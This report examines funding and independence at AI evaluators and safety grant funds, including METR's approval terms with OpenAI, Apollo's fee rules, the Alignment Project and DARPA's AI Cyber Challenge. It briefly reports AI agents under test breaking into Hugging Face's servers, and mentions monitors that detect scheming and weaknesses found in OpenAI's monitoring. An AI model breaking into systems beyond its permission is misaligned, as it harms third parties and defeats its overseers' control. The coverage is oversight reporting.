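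In August 2026, Google DeepMind, MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other organisations tested a Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment, in a pilot meant to address the risk of leaks during testing. Isaac and colleagues write that the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The environment runs on Google's own cloud, so evaluators rely on cryptographic checks to confirm that Google can't look inside. If those checks are reliable, an evaluator could test a company's private model without showing the company any of the questions, even if the company had helped pay for the test.

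## METR and Apollo Research: evaluators that refuse or charge fees

Epoch AI does paid work for some of the companies whose models it tests. METR and Apollo Research, which both examine advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, disagree on whether evaluators should do this. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, refuses AI companies' money. Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive the people who run them, asks the companies to pay.

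METR gives its rules on its website, and Apollo published some of its own in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025):

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for an evaluation | Refuses it | Generally asks for the market price, whatever the result |
| Other money from companies it evaluates | Refuses it | Refuses grants and investments |
| Donations from AI companies' employees | Refuses them | No published rule |
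| Free use of companies' models | Accepts it | No published rule |
| Conflicts of interest among staff | Reduces them where it can and discloses the rest | Bars anyone with a financial interest from that evaluation |

### The case for refusing company money

METR gets most of its money from donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which oversees the largest AI models sold in the EU. According to METR's *Updates*, by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

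An AI company that dislikes a METR report cannot cut METR's income. METR can also study questions that no company would pay it to study. But it depends on donors instead, and they cover the cost of checking some of the world's richest companies.

METR has tightened its rule on donations. In an earlier appeal for funds, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, and kept such gifts below half of its funding. Now, according to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept any donation made "by or at the direction of" an employee of a frontier AI company, meaning a developer of the most advanced models. The words "at the direction of" cover gifts from funds that pay out on a donor's instructions, which wealthy people often use.

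The stricter rule makes sense because many of these employees own shares in their employer, and a damaging report could lower their value. But as published, the rule covers only employees, so a former employee or outside investor with just as many shares could presumably still donate.

### The case for charging a fee

Apollo argues that evaluators should be fairly paid and that their field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Financial auditing is the obvious comparison, because companies pay the accountants who check their books. Fees make developers pay for testing products they expect to profit from. Fee income also grows with the number of models that need testing, while a donor's budget may not. Fees would also help evaluators hire. Barnes wrote that METR competes with AI companies for staff and that their "skyrocketing" pay had limited its recruitment.

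Apollo's restrictions are designed to stop developers from rewarding it for favourable findings. If a developer offered $200,000 for an evaluation and another $100,000 for finding the model safe, Apollo would refuse, because it takes no work where the pay depends on the outcome. If the developer instead paid a flat $200,000 and offered a $100,000 research grant after a favourable report, Apollo would refuse the grant, because it accepts no other grants from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

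Neither restriction covers future contracts. If a developer orders three evaluations a year at $200,000 each, the evaluator still earns its full fee for a harsh first report. But if the developer then takes the other two evaluations to a competitor, the evaluator loses $400,000 in revenue. The evaluator can foresee this loss even if nobody threatens it. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but only a few companies build frontier models.

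Apollo could reduce the problem by limiting how much of its income comes from any one client, or by publishing what each client pays. Its published norms include neither, and the word "generally" in its rule on fees leaves room for exceptions that readers might never hear about. Apollo also starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify sharing more. It has a good reason for this, which is to keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it also means readers can't infer anything from Apollo's silence about a client.

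### Free credits and access that money can't buy

METR doesn't take cash from AI companies, but it takes a great deal of in-kind support. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 used about $400,000 in free credits.

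METR could have paid that bill, which is about 0.6 percent of the $71 million. Paying for everything would be harder, because twenty investigations of that size a year would cost $8 million, about a third of METR's annual budget from the commitments if they have to last three years. The credits are therefore a substantial subsidy, and Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives, but METR could give up some of the credits and keep operating.

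It could not do the same with access to unreleased models. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its internal practices. METR could not have bought any of this, and it has relied on such help for most of its work. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

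A company could punish METR for a critical report by leaving it out of the next test, and the company would lose nothing by doing so. METR's rule against taking company money doesn't prevent this. A paid evaluator faces the same risk and would also lose its fee.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has not behaved this way. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Anthropic had supplied non-public material for the review, and METR found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR repeated this judgement in the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR then evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic in September, and published two more reviews of the company's risk reports in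 October and November. One company's reaction to one bad review doesn't show what others would do, but more evidence of this kind would change minds.

Access also limits what METR's staff can say. METR tells them not to use non-public information when commenting on AI developers, and it restricts knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by an animal codename. Staff may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should not say that no company is close to a certain capability, except in an official communication. Developers would be unlikely to share secrets on other terms. But the outsiders who know most about unreleased models can't use what they have seen to correct a misleading public statement.

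### Conflicts that don't involve money

METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers more than payments. METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority" and commits to disclosing in each report any conflicts it could not remove. One such disclosure appears in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a blog post that concludes METR is not. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

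Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually count as conflicted. Apollo's recusal rule would not solve this problem, because it covers only financial interests. METR could apply a stricter rule to close friends and partners, but finding evaluators who understand frontier models and know nobody who builds them would be much harder.

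*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found the same names recurring across the members' boards and staff. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. When two evaluators share advisers, their agreement gives a reader less assurance, though the overlap does not make their reports wrong.

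Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR would not dispute much of this. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The disagreement is about how companies use METR's name. When Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators in September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor, Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

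### OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports

METR's reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) include a "note on independence". In the last two, METR discloses that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement.

METR says in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts that rested on information since made public. This power to approve publication was broader than OpenAI's right at Epoch AI, where it could delay the disclosure of its own name but not a score. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

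By METR's account, OpenAI used this power lightly. Lucas Sato of METR listed the material removed from the GPT-5 report: details and exact wording from a checklist of assurances by OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent the company. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions or tone. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and published the report on the 19th, so the review took at most five days. METR says it made no changes to the conclusions, takeaways or tone of that report or the one on GPT-5.6 Sol, and no other changes it considered problematic.

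METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers will share more technical detail if they can check that an evaluator doesn't publish it by accident. It also had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidentiality, not for approving conclusions about safety. Protecting confidentiality is a good reason to let a company remove trade secrets, but it doesn't justify a legal right to block conclusions, and METR doesn't claim that it does. A contract could have put the informal understanding in writing.

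The clause requiring OpenAI's approval to publish conclusions based on confidential information matters even if OpenAI never withholds approval. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol included a reassuring judgement about OpenAI's ability to catch dangerous behaviour, based partly on incidents that OpenAI had described to METR in confidence. If METR had found those incidents alarming, OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing that judgement, and readers would have seen only the test results based on public information. Because a favourable judgement was more likely to be published, it deserves a little less weight than it would without the approval clause.

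METR does at least tell readers about the clause, which the authors of sponsored medical trials do not always do.

### Terms for Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic wrote its own risk reports and METR critiqued them, a reversal of the usual roles. For the first of these critiques, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the missing passages mattered and comment on whether removing them was appropriate. For its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) read an unredacted version and committed to publishing an updated review if changes to the public text materially affected its opinions.

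METR got better publication terms in a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies, and none of them had the right to approve it. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

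METR discloses the remaining limits in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, up to the point where it approved the use of its information. The report names four participants, but readers could not have known if a fifth had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked METR's findings. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR noted this only when it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without a note.

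METR also sometimes chose to leave out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Dropping a claim it can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, because a regulator or a large customer would want to know which company was taking more risk. METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies, and says it stands by its conclusions.

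The public report did not require approval, which was progress, but this applied only to that exercise. In June, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. METR took no payment, and OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publicly describe the general scope and terms of their work.

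OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact any non-public information. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators included marked paraphrases of some of the others. They stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR had put a similar statement on the joint report earlier in the year. These statements are useful, though readers have to trust METR's view of what was important.

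After OpenAI commented on the draft, the investigators made corrections and edited its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". By contrast, METR had said in June that OpenAI's review had not changed its tone. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted it. They stand by their substantive findings.

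Their worry was reasonable. OpenAI did not have to let them in, and it gave them generous access. It planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice after the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The team got six days on site and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A more combative team might have written a more critical report based on much less evidence. But OpenAI had influenced how a report on its own conduct read without paying the investigators, and Apollo's rules on fees would not have prevented that.

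### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR published its findings in late August. About five weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its public statement on Friday 9 October, the day after the researchers posted a letter they had sent to the company's leadership. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports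 that OpenAI also responded with an internal memo.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR but gave no further details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

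OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved or which policy the researchers broke, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. METR has strict confidentiality rules for its own staff and would presumably expect a company to enforce similar ones. But an evaluator inside a company learns a lot from employees who answer questions freely. If employees believe they could be fired for talking to METR, METR will learn less, even if its contract with the company stays the same.

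OpenAI did not publicly cut off METR. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses. The test must have begun by about 1 October, around the time of the dismissals, so OpenAI had probably agreed to it before then.

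## The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project: company money in shared grant funds

METR and Apollo Research deal with AI companies directly, so each needs its own rules about taking their money. A pooled fund puts an administrator between the companies and the researchers. The AI Safety Fund and the UK government's Alignment Project both work at least partly this way, and both have taken money from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

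### How pooling protects a researcher

Suppose four companies each give $2.5 million to a fund, which makes 20 grants of $500,000. One grantee then publishes a study that embarrasses one of the companies. If that company had paid the researcher directly, it could refuse to pay for the next project, and the researcher would lose $500,000. With a pooled fund, the company can only withhold its next $2.5 million. That would cut the next round from 20 grants to 15, but the researcher could still win one of them.

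The administrator has less protection, because it would lose a quarter of its budget. To avoid that, it might turn down researchers who seem likely to annoy a donor.

Whether pooling works therefore depends on who controls the grants and their results. The people who write the call for proposals can exclude a subject before anyone applies, and the people who choose the reviewers can affect which proposals score well. A donor that approves the final awards has most of the power it would have had by paying researchers directly, and one that owns the results can keep them private.

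### The AI Safety Fund under an outside administrator

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial funding at over $10 million, including gifts from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype). Earlier that year, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their models. The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise, so the companies' donations also counted towards a public commitment.

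The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund, but not entirely independently of the companies. The fund's advisory committee was to include "experts from AI companies" as well as independent experts and people experienced in grantmaking. Meridian wrote in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the technical and operational expertise of the Forum's members.

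For the first round, in April 2024, the fund invited particular researchers instead of holding an open competition. It also paid only for research on deployed models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule is practical because few outsiders can get access to unreleased models, but it excluded the models that companies use only internally, which the public knows least about.

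Open calls, or requests for proposals (RFPs), followed in November and December 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for tests of whether models can find and exploit new flaws, and for "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents asked for ways to verify an agent's identity and detect tampering. Applicants could propose other topics within each field.

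In both calls, the fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. The promise is useful, but outsiders would struggle to check it because they can't see which proposals the fund rejected or why.

### The 11 grants of December 2025

The fund chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. At most 11 percent of proposals succeeded, and the average grant was at least $455,000.

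SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do security work with and without AI tools. Most of the 11 projects either measure what AI systems can do or develop ways to oversee them. Rival developers can easily agree to pay for such work because they all need it, as with Alpha-Omega's repairs.

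Apollo Research also received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo refuses grants from companies it evaluates, but such companies provided much of the fund's money. The grant is consistent with Apollo's rule only if the fund counts as a separate donor, which was easier to argue while Meridian ran it.

### What changed when Meridian closed

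In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, which four of the fund's donors had founded, began managing the fund itself. The Forum had earlier described the fund on its website as "administered independently" by Meridian. On the current version of the page, *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum says it manages the fund directly.

The change may have had little effect on the 11 grants. Applications closed in January 2025, more than four months before Meridian announced its closure, so Meridian may have done most of the reviewing. The Forum mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't say who made the final choices or when.

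The change matters more for the money that is left. The Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects targeting "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security research. It should be good at finding them, because its members know where their own safety work gets stuck. But a researcher whose findings might embarrass those members would now have to ask their association for the money. The promise to welcome critics was made when Meridian ran the fund, and it is harder to rely on now that the donors' association does. The Forum could restore much of the lost separation between donors and grant decisions by giving the final say to a named panel with no staff from its member companies.

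### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The first backers included Anthropic, AWS, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, bringing its total funding to over £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million but gives no figure for Microsoft's. OpenAI's share is about 21 percent of the whole fund and 47 percent of the £12 million the new partners brought.

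The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60.

| | AI Safety Fund (December 2025) | Alignment Project (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 100 | over 800 |
| Awards | 11 | 60 |
| Success rate | 11% at most | 7.5% at most |
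| Total | over $5 million | over £27 million |
| Average grant | about $455,000 | about £450,000 |

At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its donation, £450,000 is about $600,000, so the Alignment Project's average grant was roughly a third larger. This average assumes that the institute awarded the full £27 million, and some of that may have been computing credits, which the project offers along with cash.

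The institute made most of the early decisions itself. It wrote the list of research priorities, and its own researchers, called research sponsors, judged the short first-stage proposals. This stage eliminated about seven in eight applicants. It was scheduled to last only a week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, although the sponsors could have started on early applications sooner.

Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a research sponsor to improve the plan and budget. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals, because they might have argued for those they had helped to write. A selection board then decided which projects to fund. This division of work is sensible, but the independent panel saw only about one proposal in eight.

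Seven outside experts also guide the project's direction and research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, although Google is not among the project's listed backers. Another is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit, LawZero, won one of the 60 grants. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and there is no sign that Bengio helped choose LawZero. But the institute featured LawZero's work in its announcement and named Bengio as the founder without mentioning that he also advises the Alignment Project.

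### Donors can score applications

The UK government hosts the Alignment Project, but company donors still have formal power in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Funders can also issue their own contracts on different terms.

The Alignment Project is therefore only partly a pooled fund. If a company scored the applications, chose which to fund and signed its own contracts with the researchers, it would be making ordinary grants through a shared application form. The institute did not say in its announcement whether any company had done this.

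OpenAI says that it did not influence the selection. It writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money (about $7.5 million) paid for additional projects that had already passed review. The dates fit this account, since applicants had to submit their final proposals by October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and OpenAI's contribution for another 12. OpenAI does not say who decided which approved projects would get the extra money.

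Company interests can also affect the scoring less directly. One of the project's five criteria is whether a proposal is "actionable", and for this the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants to consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs". Research that companies can use is often valuable to everyone, but the criterion makes it slightly easier to get funding for a method that developers want than for a study they would prefer nobody did.

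The awards don't look like work AI companies would have commissioned. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and researchers at Stanford are testing a training method with more predictable results. These projects are further from a product than most of the AI Safety Fund's tests and monitors. They fit OpenAI's stated reason for giving, which was that outside researchers should explore ideas that don't match any one company's plans.

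### The second round that did not open

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 awards, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By August, it had stated on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason.

This disappointed the more than 700 unsuccessful applicants, whom the institute had told they could revise their proposals for future rounds. A donor that gives only once cannot threaten to withhold a renewal, so grantees and administrators have less reason to please it. But researchers cannot build a team on funding that may not be repeated, and if they need more money after a year or two, they may have to go to the companies directly.

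### Ownership and publication

Researchers funded by the Alignment Project own what they produce. In the standard contract for government-funded projects, DSIT (the institute's parent department) gets a permanent, free licence to use the material to support other projects. It can publish the material, sell it or pass these rights to others. OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath problems let it keep them from its rivals, but no funder could do that under DSIT's contract.

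DSIT could use its licence to publish work that a researcher had never released. It could also let companies, including donors, use the work, though the contract gives donors no automatic right to it. The institute tells applicants that the licence goes to "the Alignment Project", which could be read to include the companies that back it. The contract avoids this ambiguity by giving the licence to DSIT.

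The rules on publication are less clear. When applicants asked whether funders would have to approve their papers, the institute said it would probably depend on the funder and advised them to check before sharing results. DSIT's clauses on ownership, confidentiality and publicity do not require researchers to submit papers for approval, and its contract lets them spend grant money on publishing. A company's contract could still include an approval right like the one OpenAI had over METR's reports. There is no evidence that any company asked for one, but the institute could have ruled out such rights for every partner.

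DSIT's contract also gives the government considerable power over the research. The department can change the funded work or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice, and either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. The department can also stop paying, or demand its money back, if an employee of the grantee "brings the Authority into disrepute". That clause is probably meant for fraud and other misconduct, but its literal wording could also cover a researcher whose findings embarrassed the government.

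The AI Safety Fund scored proposals partly on whether applicants planned to release their work under an open-source licence, unless that would be dangerous or breach someone's privacy. It also scored their plans for getting feedback from other researchers. The Forum said in 2024 that results would be available on the fund's website. Each call linked to a template of the fund's grant agreement, so applicants could check its terms before applying.

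### What neither fund discloses

When they announced their grantees, neither fund named the people who scored the proposals or approved the awards. The announcements also omit which donor's money went to which project, and whether a company scored, objected to or asked for any proposal. Neither fund has published a full breakdown of what each donor gave, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is the only company contribution to either fund with a published figure.

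The reviewers' names are the most important missing information, because readers could use them to check for links to the donors, as critics did with METR's staff and board. Funds sometimes keep reviewers anonymous so that rejected applicants can't pressure them, but a fund can list everyone who took part without showing who scored which application. For an earlier grant programme, the UK AI Security Institute named the chair of its expert panel and said that more than 150 external reviewers had taken part.

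The institute could also easily publish what each donor contributed and whether that donor scored any proposals. OpenAI says it had no say over the awards, and any company for which that is true would benefit from having the institute confirm it.

### Should the institute take money from companies it tests?

The best argument for accepting the money is that it pays for outside research, not the institute's own tests. OpenAI's £5.6 million covers about 12 average projects that taxpayers would otherwise have had to fund or forgo. If the institute had refused, OpenAI could have run its own grant programme and had its own staff write the call for proposals and choose the winners. A government process with an independent panel is a better way to spend the same money.

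OpenAI also makes a reasonable case for having the institute as administrator. The institute already had expert reviewers and a large pool of proposals, while building a new organisation would have taken time and used up part of the grant. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer OpenAI's contribution, which adds some distance between the company and the institute.

The case against accepting donations from AI companies is that they give the institute a second reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It already depends on them for access to their models. It tells potential recruits that it has "priority access to top models", and developers could make that access slower or narrower. If the institute found a serious weakness in an OpenAI model a month before it hoped to announce another OpenAI donation, its testers might publish exactly what they found, but their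 managers would have a reason to wait or to soften the wording.

Ministers have also presented the companies' support as a government success. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, called the help from OpenAI and Microsoft "invaluable" when he announced it at an international summit on AI. A public dispute with OpenAI would therefore be awkward, and civil servants can see that without the company telling them.

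The donation could also weaken public trust in the institute. The trade news site UKTN ran the headline *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute*, although the money was for the grant programme. If a technology publication can give that impression, many other people will probably conclude that OpenAI pays the institute that tests its models. The institute would then find it harder to convince them that a favourable test result was honest.

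The money probably gives OpenAI little leverage. The government could replace the £5.6 million, but it could not buy access to a model that OpenAI refused to share. There is no sign that a donation has affected any of the institute's tests. But the institute has taken on a conflict of interest that it could largely have avoided. The research councils of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, ran the selection for the institute's earlier grant programme, and UKRI also backs the Alignment Project. The government could have asked UKRI to collect the companies' money and choose the projects, with the institute giving technical advice but not raising funds from the developers it tests.

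## Government funding: a DARPA contest, a declined grant and a contract near expiry

A government agency usually has no AI model or security product to sell, so its money avoids the commercial conflict of interest in much of the funding for OWASP and Alpha-Omega. In 2025 the US government paid millions of dollars in prizes for AI systems that repair open-source code. But government funding has other weaknesses. That same year, the US government came within a day of letting the contract for the world's main catalogue of software flaws expire, and it offered the makers of Python a security grant on terms they refused.

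### How DARPA's contest worked

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for two years with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that search code for flaws and repair them. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, writes that the rules prohibited human interaction. A system scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed (for example, with an input that crashes the program) and patching it correctly. Speed and accuracy also counted.

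Rewarding patches turned out to be a good decision, since fixes were what maintainers lacked most by 2026.

DARPA awarded $2 million to each of seven teams at the semifinal in August 2024 (DARPA, 2024). The top three teams in the final a year later won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that integrate their systems into software used in critical infrastructure. These prizes total $23.9 million, nearly twice what AI companies gave Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March 2026.

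In a contest, the funder does not have to guess which approach will work, but teams have to spend money before they know whether they will win any. The semifinal prizes reduced that problem for the seven finalists.

### What the systems found

The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs for the final. The systems found 54 (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 percent found and 25 percent patched at the semifinal. These totals combine the results of all seven teams, so a maintainer running only one of the systems would probably find fewer flaws.

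The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced 11 patches for these flaws, all of them for Java programs, according to CyberScoop. Six flaws are too few to show that the systems can't repair C, especially since they patched planted flaws about equally well in both languages. Still, the result is disappointing because Linux, OpenSSL and curl are written mainly in C, and their maintainers were among those struggling with AI-generated reports a year later.

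DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they are, because a bounty is paid only for a flaw that the project accepts, while the $152 is an average over all tasks, including those on which a system found nothing. The $152 also leaves out the cost of building the systems.

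### Company credits and the released code

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, and smaller amounts for the semifinal. They also provided technical support. Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal, and Microsoft and OpenSSF supplied experts. The credits for the final were worth $1.05 million, less than a twentieth of the prize money. DARPA could probably have paid for them itself, so the companies had little leverage over the contest. Having three suppliers also gave the teams less reason to depend on one company's model.

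DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems under a recognised open-source licence. Four did so on the day of the final, and all seven systems were available by late September 2025, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). DARPA also promised to publish the test problems and the data recorded during the contest, which would let outsiders test newer systems on the same problems. A company that had paid $23.9 million for this research would have had a strong reason to keep at least some of it private.

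The code is free, but a project that gave one of the systems 50 tasks a month at the contest's average cost would pay $7,600 a month, or about $91,000 a year. Much of that would go to the company that supplied the model, so the firms that donated credits could gain customers from the contest. Falling model prices should make the systems cheaper to run, though.

An open licence lets maintainers use the systems but doesn't fund installation or updates. DARPA's extra $1.4 million was for installation. The three winning teams told CyberScoop that they planned to put most of their winnings into further research or look for ways to sell the technology, so some later improvements may not be free.

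The systems also faced much stronger competition within about a year. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, compared with 18 from the contest. But many of Anthropic's reports were unchecked. The contest's methods for proving a flaw and testing a patch could also still be useful with newer models.

### The grant that Python turned down

The Python Software Foundation (PSF) looks after the Python programming language and the Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers download add-on software. In January 2025 it made its first application for government money, asking the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $1.5 million to improve the security of both. After several rounds of proposals and months of vetting, the NSF recommended the project for funding, although only 36 percent of new applicants succeed on their first attempt.

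The PSF then saw the conditions. *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* (Pam, 2025) reproduces the foundation's explanation. For the length of the grant, the PSF would have had to promise not to "operate any programs that advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The same sentence also ruled out "discriminatory equity ideology" and ended "in violation of Federal anti-discrimination laws". The promise would have covered everything the PSF did, including work the grant did not fund. If the PSF had broken it, the NSF could have taken back money it had already paid.

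The clause can be read in two ways. If the words about breaking the law apply to the whole sentence, it banned only programmes that were already illegal. If they apply only to "discriminatory equity ideology", it banned any programme that promotes diversity, which is how the PSF understood it. The PSF asked its contacts at the NSF to clarify the terms and looked at what other organisations had done, but found no way to accept the grant. Its mission statement commits it to supporting "a diverse and international community of Python programmers".

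The uncertainty was a financial risk for the PSF because the NSF could reclaim money already spent. If the PSF had spent $1.2 million on engineers and the NSF then decided that the PSF's support for a women's programming group broke the clause, the PSF could have had to repay it all from other income, even if the engineers had done exactly what the NSF wanted. Willison (2025) puts the PSF's annual budget at less than $6 million, so the repayment would have exceeded a fifth of that budget.

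According to SQ Magazine, the PSF's board voted unanimously to withdraw. The foundation announced the decision on 27 October 2025. Nobody in the dispute had objected to the security work.

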